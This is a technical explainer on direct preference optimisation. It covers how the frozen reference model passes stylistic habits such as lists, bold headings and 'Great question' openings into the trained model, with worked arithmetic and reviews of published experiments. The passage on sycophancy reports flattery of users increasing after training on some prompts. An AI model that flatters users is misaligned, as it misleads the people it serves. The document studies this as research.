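# How the reference model in direct preference optimisation carries stylistic habits into the trained model

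## Direct preference optimisation and its reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the most successful way of turning such judgements into a helpful model. RLHF needs a second network to score responses and a training loop in which the model keeps generating new text. DPO needs neither; it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, with a loss function close to that of an ordinary classifier. Developers adopted it quickly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

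DPO keeps one component of RLHF, a frozen earlier model called the reference model. For each response in the training data, the loss compares the probability under the policy (the model being trained) with the probability under the reference model. The reference model already has its own style, including a typical response length, a typical layout and phrases it uses often. Training can preserve some of these habits and strengthen or weaken others. The result depends on the comparison in the loss, the starting weights and the preference data, three factors that are easy to confuse.

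### From imitation to preference pairs

A language model reads a prompt x and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response y is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

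Such products shrink fast. A reply of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of about 10⁻²⁹. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: log π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

After pretraining on large amounts of text, the usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's weights θ so as to raise the log-probability of those responses. The loss, in the notation of Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, is the average over the examples of

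−log π_θ(y|x)

Supervised fine-tuning produces the SFT model. The training loss sums over every token of an example, whether the token carries the content of the answer or only its style.

Choosing the better of two responses is often less work for an annotator than writing a good response for the model to imitate. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l stand for "win" and "lose"). In an example from the documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation of direct preference optimisation, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is " blue." and the rejected response is " green."

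To learn from verdicts like this one, a training method needs some assumption about how they come about. DPO, like most RLHF, uses the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952 on paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and the probability that an annotator picks one response over another depends on the two rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

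Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give even odds. A reward lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

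### The objective with a KL penalty

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs. They then train the policy π_θ to produce responses with high reward, while a penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference model π_ref. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

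The sum runs over all possible responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it becomes large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. With the penalty in place, the goal of training is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient β is a positive number that sets the price of departure, so a larger β means a stronger hold of the reference model.

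Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far from such text may get high scores for bad responses. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since a policy without it could end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the observation that this objective has an exact solution on paper. Written out for a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average, over responses from the policy π, of

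r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π*, the average to minimise is equal to KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π* itself, or in short form

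π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

This was known before DPO, and nobody could do much with it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome constant is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes their difference. What remains is a formula for the annotator's choice that contains only probabilities under two language models:

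P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( β log [π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The last step replaces π* with the trainable policy π_θ and fits its weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the recorded preferences most probable. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the expression above.

A regrouping of its terms makes the role of the reference model easier to see. Following Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, define the policy margin and the reference margin as

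Δ_θ = log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)

Δ_ref = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)

Each margin measures how strongly a model favours the chosen response over the rejected one, and is negative if the model gives the rejected response the higher probability. The DPO loss is then

loss = −log σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) )

The derivation assumes that annotators behave as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and real ones may not. Without making that assumption, Pan and colleagues derived the policy that minimises the loss. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions π_w and π_l, this policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β). A ratio of frequencies in the data takes the place of the reward, and the reference model is still a multiplying factor.

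### Why the reference model stays, and where the policy starts

The reference model enters the loss only as Δ_ref, a fixed number for each pair. Lambert points out that developers can run the reference model over the dataset once before training, store its log-probabilities and then train without it, which halves peak memory.

The DPO loss contains a reference term because DPO solves the same penalised objective as RLHF, and the penalty depends on π_ref. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives a further reason: without the reference term, a preference loss could reward responses that were already likely before preference training, when its purpose is to reward those that the training has made more likely.

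Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones with no reference model in the loss. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. This is weaker evidence for the reference model than it seems, because the method also lacked DPO's weighting, which gives less weight to pairs that the policy already orders well relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues blame the missing weights in one place and the unconstrained lowering of probabilities in another, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

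In the standard recipe, the reference model is the SFT model, and the policy begins as an exact copy of it. At the first step, Δ_θ therefore equals Δ_ref, and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693 for every pair of responses. Hugging Face's trainer follows this recipe by default, using the policy as it stood before training if the developer names no reference model. Where Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model, they fitted a substitute to the chosen responses.

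So DPO uses the SFT model in two ways. Training starts from its weights, and the loss compares the model being trained against it. If the finished model shares a trait with the SFT model, either use could be the reason, and comparing the two models alone is not enough to tell which.

### A worked pair

Take the pair about the sky, and suppose that each response consists of two tokens, the colour and the full stop. The probabilities that follow are invented for the arithmetic. Let the reference model give " blue" a probability of 0.30 and " green" 0.02, and the full stop 0.5 after either. The responses then have probabilities 0.15 and 0.01, and the reference margin is

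Δ_ref = log(0.15/0.01) = log 15 ≈ 2.71

After some training, suppose that the policy gives the two responses probabilities of 0.18 and 0.005. The policy margin is

Δ_θ = log(0.18/0.005) = log 36 ≈ 3.58

The margins differ by about 0.88. With β = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the loss is −log σ(0.088) ≈ 0.650, a little below the starting value of 0.693.

The policy now assigns "blue" 36 times the probability of "green", yet the loss has hardly moved, because most of that preference was there at the start and the DPO loss depends only on the change from the reference model. If the reference model had assigned the two colours equal probability (Δ_ref = 0), the same policy would have a loss of −log σ(0.358) ≈ 0.530.

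### The implicit reward and what it leaves open

The quantity inside the loss has a reading of its own. Rafailov and colleagues treat

β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

as the score that the policy assigns to a response, its implicit reward. It is positive where training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model and negative where training has made it less probable. In the example, "blue." has an implicit reward of about 0.018 and "green." of about −0.069.

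Preference data can determine a reward function only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by such a constant give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. In theory this ambiguity is harmless, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to one, which fixes the constant.

A real dataset, however, has only one or a few pairs for each prompt, so a pair's total probability can rise or fall while other responses make up the difference. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. The loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses shift by the same amount. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as having two probabilities to learn for each pair but only one constraint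 from the loss. In the sky example, a policy that gives the two responses probabilities of 0.09 and 0.0025 also has a ratio of 36 and a loss of 0.650, although the probability of "blue." has fallen from 0.15 under the reference model. The loss does not determine which other responses receive the lost probability.

The gap is wider for responses that appear in none of the preference pairs. Pan and colleagues state as a theorem that a step of DPO training leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. This can be literally true only for an idealised policy in which each response's probability changes independently. A neural network uses the same weights for all its responses, so an update on one pair also shifts the probabilities of many other responses. A safer interpretation is that the loss has no term for an unseen response, and any change in its probability is a side effect of updates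 on other responses.

To close the gap, Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into a part that depends on the preference labels and a part that holds the policy near the reference model, then extend the second part from the labelled pairs to all possible responses. If this extended loss has an optimum, every unlabelled response has the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability there. The extended loss cannot feasibly be computed exactly because it covers every possible response, and standard DPO estimates the second part from the labelled pairs alone.

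The loss therefore does not tie the policy to the reference model over most of the text a model could write. If the policy stays close to the reference model there anyway, the more likely cause is that it began as a copy and was trained in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, and Lambert recalls that DPO came into wide use only after people discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates.

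### Stylistic habits

A stylistic habit is a measurable regularity of form or manner that the content of the response does not require. Three examples are easy to count:

- the share of responses that contain a list
- the mean length of responses, in words or tokens
- the share of responses that open with praise or agreement, such as "Great question" or "You're right"

A habit in this sense is a property of the model's whole distribution over responses, so a single response cannot show that a model has it. The probability that a model answers prompt x with a list is the sum of π(y|x) over all responses y that contain a list, and hardly any of those responses appear in a preference pair.

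Separating stylistic habits from what the content requires takes some judgement. A recipe may well need numbered steps, while an answer to a yes-or-no question seldom does. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by giving the reference model and the trained model the same prompts and counting the same feature in both sets of responses. Apart from sampling noise, any difference in the counts then comes from the models rather than the content.

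## How a habit of the reference model enters the trained model

The best policy under the penalised objective, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), includes the reference model's probabilities as a factor. A habit of the reference model therefore carries over to the best policy unless the reward is lower for responses that show it, and the formula shows how much carries over.

### The odds rule

Take two responses to the same prompt that differ only in one habit. Response a gives its content as a list, and response b gives the same content in paragraphs. Dividing the formula for a by the formula for b removes the normalising constant Z(x) and leaves

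π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] × exp(Δr/β)

where Δr = r(x, a) − r(x, b) is the extra reward that the list earns. The trained odds equal the reference odds times exp(Δr/β).

If raters are indifferent to lists, Δr is zero, the exponential is 1, and the trained model keeps exactly the reference model's odds. If raters like lists, Δr is positive and the habit becomes stronger than in the reference model. If they dislike lists, Δr is negative and the habit shrinks, but it shrinks from the reference odds, so a mild dislike can leave most of it in place.

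The Bradley–Terry model converts a split among raters into a reward difference. If a share p of them prefer the list, then Δr = log(p/(1 − p)), and the factor exp(Δr/β) becomes (p/(1 − p)) to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent rule for raters who disagree. In their example 80% of raters prefer one response and β is 0.1, and the best policy produces that response 99.9999% of the time. (The figure assumes that the reference model gives both responses equal probability.)

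On a log scale, the product becomes a sum. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses this to split the reward into one term for each rewarded concept, such as a tone or a kind of formatting. Each concept then adds its own adjustment to the log-probability under the starting model. The split is valid only if the concepts are statistically independent, and styles often are not.

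### A model that uses lists 80% of the time

Suppose that the reference model answers with a list 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. The odds rule gives these list rates for the best policy:

| Raters' split, list : no list | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 80% | 80% |
| 60:40 | 85.7% | 99.6% |
| 40:60 | 72.7% | 6.5% |

With a 60:40 split, exp(Δr) is 1.5. At β = 1, the odds rise from 4 to 6, a rate of six in seven. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 57.7, so the odds rise to about 231.

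At β = 1, the trained model still writes a list in almost three answers out of four, even though raters prefer answers without lists by 60 to 40. For lists to appear in only half the answers, the raters' preference must cancel the reference model's 4-to-1 odds in favour of lists. This requires 1.5 to the power 1/β to equal 4, which gives β = log 1.5 / log 4 ≈ 0.29.

The outcome depends just as much on how common the habit was in the reference model. If the same raters judge a reference model that uses lists 99% of the time, and β stays at 0.1, the odds of a list fall from 99 to about 1.7, so 63% of answers still contain one. With the same preference and β, a reference model that uses lists 80% of the time ends up using them in only 6.5% of answers.

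Slocum and colleagues apply their result to synonyms, writing that if a rater has no strong preference between two words, the best policy would still choose one of them nearly all the time. This is wrong if the rater is truly indifferent, because an exact 50:50 split leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. If the rater has a slight preference, the effect depends on β. Starting from even odds, a 51:49 split gives the favoured word a rate of 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so their claim holds at the bottom of that range.

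Equal rewards can also leave a model with very little variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists them among the common settings in which the target of training is a concentrated distribution. The odds rule suggests one way this can happen. If the reference model strongly favours one of several equally rewarded forms, the best policy does too.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes amplification in an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which already used bold type and lists in a large share of its answers. Further DPO training, with answers judged by a reward model deliberately biased towards these formats, raised both shares. The baseline reward model, without the added bias, also contributed to the increase.

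### From one pair to the overall rate

Real responses with and without lists also differ in content. Summing the formula for π* over all responses of each kind shows that the trained model's overall odds of producing a list equal the reference model's odds times a ratio. The numerator is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses with lists, and the denominator is the same average over its responses without lists. If lists add a fixed Δr to the reward and the content is equally good in both groups, the ratio is exp(Δr/β), as before.

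A habit can grow even though nobody values it if answers with the habit and answers without it differ in the quality of their content. Suppose that raters care only about correctness, that a correct answer earns a reward 1 higher than an incorrect one, and that the reference model is correct in 60% of its list answers and 50% of the others. The best policy then uses lists 81.4% of the time at β = 1 and 82.8% at β = 0.1, compared with 80% for the reference model. The growth is small here because the ratio of the averages cannot exceed 0.6/0.5, however low β is.

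### Evenly split labels

So far the argument has gone through the penalised objective and its optimum. For a single pair of responses, the DPO loss gives the same rule directly. Suppose that many raters compare a and b, and a share p of them prefer a. Write z = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref), with both margins taken as the log-probability of a minus that of b. The average loss on this pair is

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z)

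Its derivative with respect to z is σ(z) − p, which is zero when z = log(p/(1 − p)). The loss is therefore lowest at

Δ_θ = Δ_ref + (1/β) log(p/(1 − p))

This is the odds rule on a log scale. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the average loss is lowest when the model's predicted log-odds match those of the raters.

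When the labels split evenly, log(p/(1 − p)) is zero and the minimum lies at Δ_θ = Δ_ref. Contradictory labels thus carry a definite instruction, which is to keep the odds of the reference model. If training on other pairs has pushed z up to 1, the average loss on this pair rises from 0.693 to 0.813, and further training on it pulls the policy back. (A loss without a reference term would pull towards even odds instead.)

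Partly random labels have a milder form of the same effect. Suppose that 60% of careful raters dislike lists, but half of all labels are coin flips. Lists then win 45% of the recorded comparisons instead of 40%. At β = 0.1, the best policy has a list rate of 35%, compared with 6.5% under careful labels. This much noise is plausible. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgements on chatbot replies, and note that much of the variation is probably random.

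Most datasets, though, contain only one label for each pair. With a single label, p is 0 or 1, and the loss has no minimum at any finite margin because it keeps falling as the policy moves further in the labelled direction. The labels can then be evenly split only across similar pairs, with the list chosen in half of them. These pairs cancel out if the model learns a general preference for or against lists. But if it memorises each pair, it can move far from the reference model on every training pair, and the even split no longer determines how often it writes lists on new prompts.

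### Where real training departs from the rule

The odds rule describes an ideal policy and assumes that rewards explain the raters' choices. Suppose that raters prefer lists to paragraphs by 60:40 and paragraphs to tables by 60:40. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that they prefer lists to tables by about 69:31. If the real figure is 90:10, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network cannot remove this error, and they distinguish it from errors caused by a limited network or limited data.

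Another assumption is coverage, which means that the reference model gives some probability to the responses that raters want. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that training with a KL penalty reweights responses that the starting model already supports and cannot add those to which it gives zero probability. A language model rarely gives any response zero probability. If a form has odds of one in a million under the reference model, raters favour it by 80:20 and β = 0.1, the odds rule multiplies its odds by 4 to the tenth power, slightly over a million, and makes it about as common as its alternative.

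So the formula is a weak barrier, and the training data are a stronger one. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, both responses in a pair come from the reference model. A form that appears once in a million responses will almost certainly be missing from such a dataset, and raters can't choose a form they never see. Bhalla and colleagues met a related limit when they planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in a model. They considered it almost impossible to teach a trait by preference training without wider damage if the SFT model hardly ever shows it, so they also planted the traits in the SFT data, in 5% of the prompts at each stage.

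The amount of data matters too. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports DPO runs on sonnet writing with very small datasets. With 65 pairs, the score for overlap with the target text rose by 0.28 points from the SFT model's score of about 42. It rose by 0.19 points with 97 pairs and didn't rise with 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts. The score measures quality rather than any particular habit, but a model that barely changes in quality has probably not moved far towards its optimum in style either.

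The rule also treats the model as able to change one habit without affecting the others. Bhalla and colleagues tested something close to this by trying to stop DPO from increasing a single formatting feature (bold type, em-dashes, emoji, horizontal rules or tables). The interventions also changed the rates of the other features, often strongly. In many cases they seem to have acted on a broad direction of "more formatting", so a rater's view of tables may well affect how much bold type the model uses.

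Finally, training reaches the optimum only if it runs to convergence, and real runs stop early, often after one pass through the data. In the standard recipe the policy starts at the reference odds, which are already optimal for a habit to which raters are indifferent, so stopping early has no effect on that habit. Stopping early leaves a habit that raters disfavour above its predicted rate and one they favour below it. In the list example with a 40:60 split and β = 0.1, a run that covers half the distance in log-odds ends at a list rate of about 35%, instead of the predicted 6.5%.

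Contextual preference accuracy, a common measure of progress, can miss this. It counts how often training has moved the odds between two responses in the direction that raters prefer, relative to the reference model. If 99% of raters prefer paragraphs to lists, a policy that lowers its list rate only from 80% to 79% could still get full marks on list-or-paragraph pairs. As Wills and colleagues point out, a high score doesn't mean that the preferred response is now the more probable one.

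### Three causes of persistence

Suppose an SFT model uses lists 80% of the time and still does after DPO. There are three possible explanations, and more than one can apply at once.

- **The reference term.** The loss has its minimum near the reference odds because labels are evenly split or β is high, and training holds the policy there.
- **The starting weights.** The policy began with the habit, and training was too short or too gentle to remove it.
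- **Missing contrast.** Both responses in most pairs have lists, so the labels contain no information about lists.

If both responses in a pair begin with "Great question!", the pair provides no contrast on that opening. The opening adds the same amount to both log-probabilities, so it cancels in both Δ_θ and Δ_ref, and the loss on this pair doesn't depend on how probable the opening is. The same is true without a reference model, as long as the loss uses only the difference between the two log-probabilities. The cancellation is only approximate when the responses share a habit but not identical opening words, as with two lists that contain different items.

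Many pairs lack contrast when both responses come from the model that has the habit. With a list rate of 80% and independent samples, 64% of pairs have two lists, 4% have none and 32% have exactly one. At a rate of 99%, only 2% of pairs have exactly one list. A strong habit is therefore hard to remove both because its odds start high and because few pairs contain any evidence against it. When two other models write the responses, the share of contrasting pairs depends on those models' habits. The ratio of the habit's frequency in chosen responses to its frequency in rejected ones then replaces the raters' preference, in line with the formula of Pan and colleagues.

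Separating the reference term from the starting weights requires two SFT models that are equally capable but differ in the habit. Say that one uses lists 80% of the time and the other 20%. An experimenter would train four policies on the same pairs, each with one list and one plain response and with evenly split labels, and would vary the starting model and the reference model independently:

| Starting model | Reference model | Final rate if the reference term dominates | Final rate if the starting weights dominate |
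|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The standard recipe corresponds to the top and bottom rows, where the two explanations predict the same result, so only the middle rows can distinguish them. The responses within a pair must differ in whether they use lists, because the reference term also acts through the difference between the two responses. If both responses in every pair contained lists, a reference model with a low list rate would have almost no way to lower the policy's list rate.

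An experiment could test whether a habit such as writing lists persists because the preference pairs lack contrast. Two runs would use the same model as both starting point and reference, and only the data would differ. Both responses in each pair would contain lists in the first run, while only the rejected response would in the second. If the habit persists in the first run but largely disappears in the second, the lack of contrast explains why it persisted.

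### One habit measured before and after training

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this last one in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They measured one habit, the number of bold section headings, in the starting model, the chosen and rejected responses, and the trained model. The starting model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. It also wrote the responses for the 16,384 training examples. Its prompts specified an exact number of bold sections, and a script checked the counts. After training, the researchers gave each trained model new prompts and averaged the number of sections in its responses.

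| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three sections moved the average number of sections towards three. DPO on pairs in which both responses had three sections left the average at 6.1, about twice the number in any training response. The average after DPO therefore came from the starting model, not the data.

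When the two responses differed by a single section, the average rose to 81.1 if the response with more sections was the chosen one and fell to 1.1 if the other was. In the upward run the model put almost every word in bold, although no training response had more than three sections. The odds rule can explain this overshoot. The response with more sections was always the chosen one, so the labels set no upper limit on the reward. If the learned reward rises by a constant amount with each section, the factor exp(r/β) is multiplied by a constant with each section. If the starting model's counts followed a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent events), a factor of about 14 for each extra section would be enough to raise the average from 5.9 to 81.

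This is good evidence that missing contrast can preserve a habit. In these runs, neither the reference term nor the starting weights preserved the habit once the pairs had contrast. The runs don't show the relative strength of those two causes, because the same model served as starting point and reference. Another limit is that every prompt asked for bold sections, so the habit was partly a response to an instruction. Each run was also a single pass through the data, and Geng and colleagues tuned the learning rate and β. Their loss divides log-probabilities by response length, so with responses of 300 tokens, their β of 10 is about as strong as 0.03 in the standard loss.

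In a more realistic comparison, Bhalla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci, an open collection of SFT and preference data. They measured how much more often each group of response features appeared in chosen than in rejected responses. This difference accounted for about 90% of the variance in the change from the SFT model to the DPO model. Bold type, emoji and tables became more frequent.

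Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, followed a different course. The SFT model already scored high on general tests, and DPO changed the score only slightly. Bhalla and colleagues found few pairs with clearly sycophantic responses outside one group of physics questions, where the preferred responses tended to be the more sycophantic ones. On prompts modelled on that group, praise for the user increased after DPO. This pattern would be expected if DPO leaves a habit largely unchanged when the responses in a pair don't differ in it, although here too the SFT model was both the starting point and the reference.

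Even a before-and-after count can mislead. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that, for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preference data, the share of responses with Markdown formatting was 0.560 in the reference model and 0.567 after DPO, a difference well within the variation between training runs (±0.034). By that count the habit simply persisted, but a separate measure of formatting bias on held-out data showed a gap of 0.067 after training. *BA-DPO* relies on the separate measure because the formatting rate barely responds to DPO in this setting.

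## Why training can stop before an unwanted habit is reversed

A DPO run that ends early leaves part of a disfavoured habit in place, partly because of how the loss gradient weights each preference pair. The weight shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, and it can become small while the policy still favours the rejected response.

### The gradient and its weight

Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the model's parameters θ a small step against the gradient. For one pair, the loss is −log σ(z) with z = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref). The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z), and Δ_ref doesn't depend on θ, so the chain rule gives

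∇loss = −β σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) ∇Δ_θ

The factor ∇Δ_θ equals ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x). A step along it raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, and the reference model plays no part in it. The reference model affects the update only through the gradient weight

w = σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref))

which lies between 0 and 1 and sets how hard the pair pulls on the policy. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as a measure of how badly the implicit reward misorders the two responses. It is also 1 minus the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the annotator's recorded choice, so a pair loses its pull as that choice becomes predictable.

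In the standard recipe, Δ_θ equals Δ_ref at the first step, so every pair starts with a weight of σ(0) = 0.5. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) regard this uniform weighting as a waste of information about the pairs.

Suppose the reference model assigns an ornate rejected answer a log-probability 20 nats higher than that of a plain chosen one. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the ornate answer is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as probable. If both answers are 300 tokens long, an average advantage of 7% per token is enough to produce this gap.

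This pair starts at weight 0.5, and so does a pair where the reference model favours the chosen answer by 20 nats. If the formula left out Δ_ref, the first pair would start at 0.88 and the second at 0.12 when β = 0.1.

If training then raises the policy margin by 20 nats on both pairs, both weights fall to σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. On the first pair, the policy is now only as likely to produce the plain answer as the ornate one. On the second, it favours the chosen answer by 40 nats and needs no further correction. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, so a pair's weight matters mostly relative to other pairs' weights. These two weights are equal, so the first pair gets no priority even though it still needs correction.

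### The loss at which a ranking flips

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, say that a policy ranks a pair correctly if it gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one, which means Δ_θ ≥ 0. They derive how low the loss must be for this to happen. Subtracting Δ_ref from both sides and multiplying by β turns the condition into z ≥ −βΔ_ref. Since −log σ(z) falls as z rises, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

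loss ≤ −log σ(−βΔ_ref)

The threshold is the starting loss of 0.693 if Δ_ref is zero, and lower if the pair is pessimistic (Δ_ref is negative). For the ornate answer with Δ_ref = −20, the loss must fall from 0.693 to below 0.127 at β = 0.1, but only to below 0.598 at β = 0.01.

| Δ_ref | β | Loss at even odds | Gradient weight at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| −20 | 0.01 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
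| −20 | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |
| −100 | 0.01 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| −100 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The product βΔ_ref determines both columns. A margin of −20 is a minor obstacle at β = 0.01, but at β = 1 the pair contributes almost no gradient by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability.

The condition is lenient when the reference model already ranks a pair correctly. With Δ_ref = +20 and β = 0.1, the loss could triple to 2.13 before the policy began to rank the pair wrongly. The average loss over a dataset can therefore fall a long way without changing any rankings, if the improvement comes from pairs already ranked correctly.

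Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real training. They ran DPO on HH-RLHF with three models and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. In a run with the open model Pythia-2.8B, the loss fell steadily, mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially misranked. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

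Released models also show little change in ranking accuracy. On a set of comparisons by several human raters, Chen and colleagues measured 41.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model before DPO and 42.1% after.

The weight never reaches zero, however, so the loss does not have its minimum at the wrong ranking. By the same paper's calculation, a policy that optimised the objective perfectly would rank most pairs correctly, though how many depends on β, but real runs end far from that optimum.

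### Premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues call the loss of pull on a pessimistic pair premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1, Δ_ref is −3 and Δ_θ is −1. The reference model favours the rejected response by 20 to 1 and the policy still favours it by 2.7 to 1, yet the weight has dropped from 0.5 to σ(−2) ≈ 0.119. (In one place their paper defines β as the reciprocal of the KL coefficient, but the loss and the experiments fit the usual convention.)

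The effect in the example is large mostly because β = 1. The paper's experiments with the standard loss tried only 0.01 and 0.1. With the same two margins, the weight would be 0.45 at β = 0.1 and 0.495 at β = 0.01, so the pair would have lost very little of its influence on training. At these values of β, premature satisfaction requires reference margins of tens or hundreds of nats. Whole responses can produce margins that large, but a difference of 3 nats is too small to matter.

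To find out how common pessimistic pairs are, Yuan and colleagues computed Δ_ref on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which GPT-4 judged the responses of various language models. They used three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the reference: the pretrained model, an SFT model, and a model further trained with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. Better-trained references produced fewer pessimistic pairs, but about 45% of pairs were still pessimistic under the SimPO-trained model.

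Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, changes one term of the loss. It replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref):

loss = −log σ( β(Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref)) )

HyPO is identical to DPO when the reference model already favours the chosen response. On a pessimistic pair, where the reference model favours the rejected response, HyPO sets the reference margin to zero. The weight becomes σ(−βΔ_θ), which stays above 0.5 until the policy gives both responses equal probability. In the example with β = 1, the weight is 0.73 instead of 0.119 under DPO. For the ornate answer at β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.88 and falls to 0.5 at equal probability.

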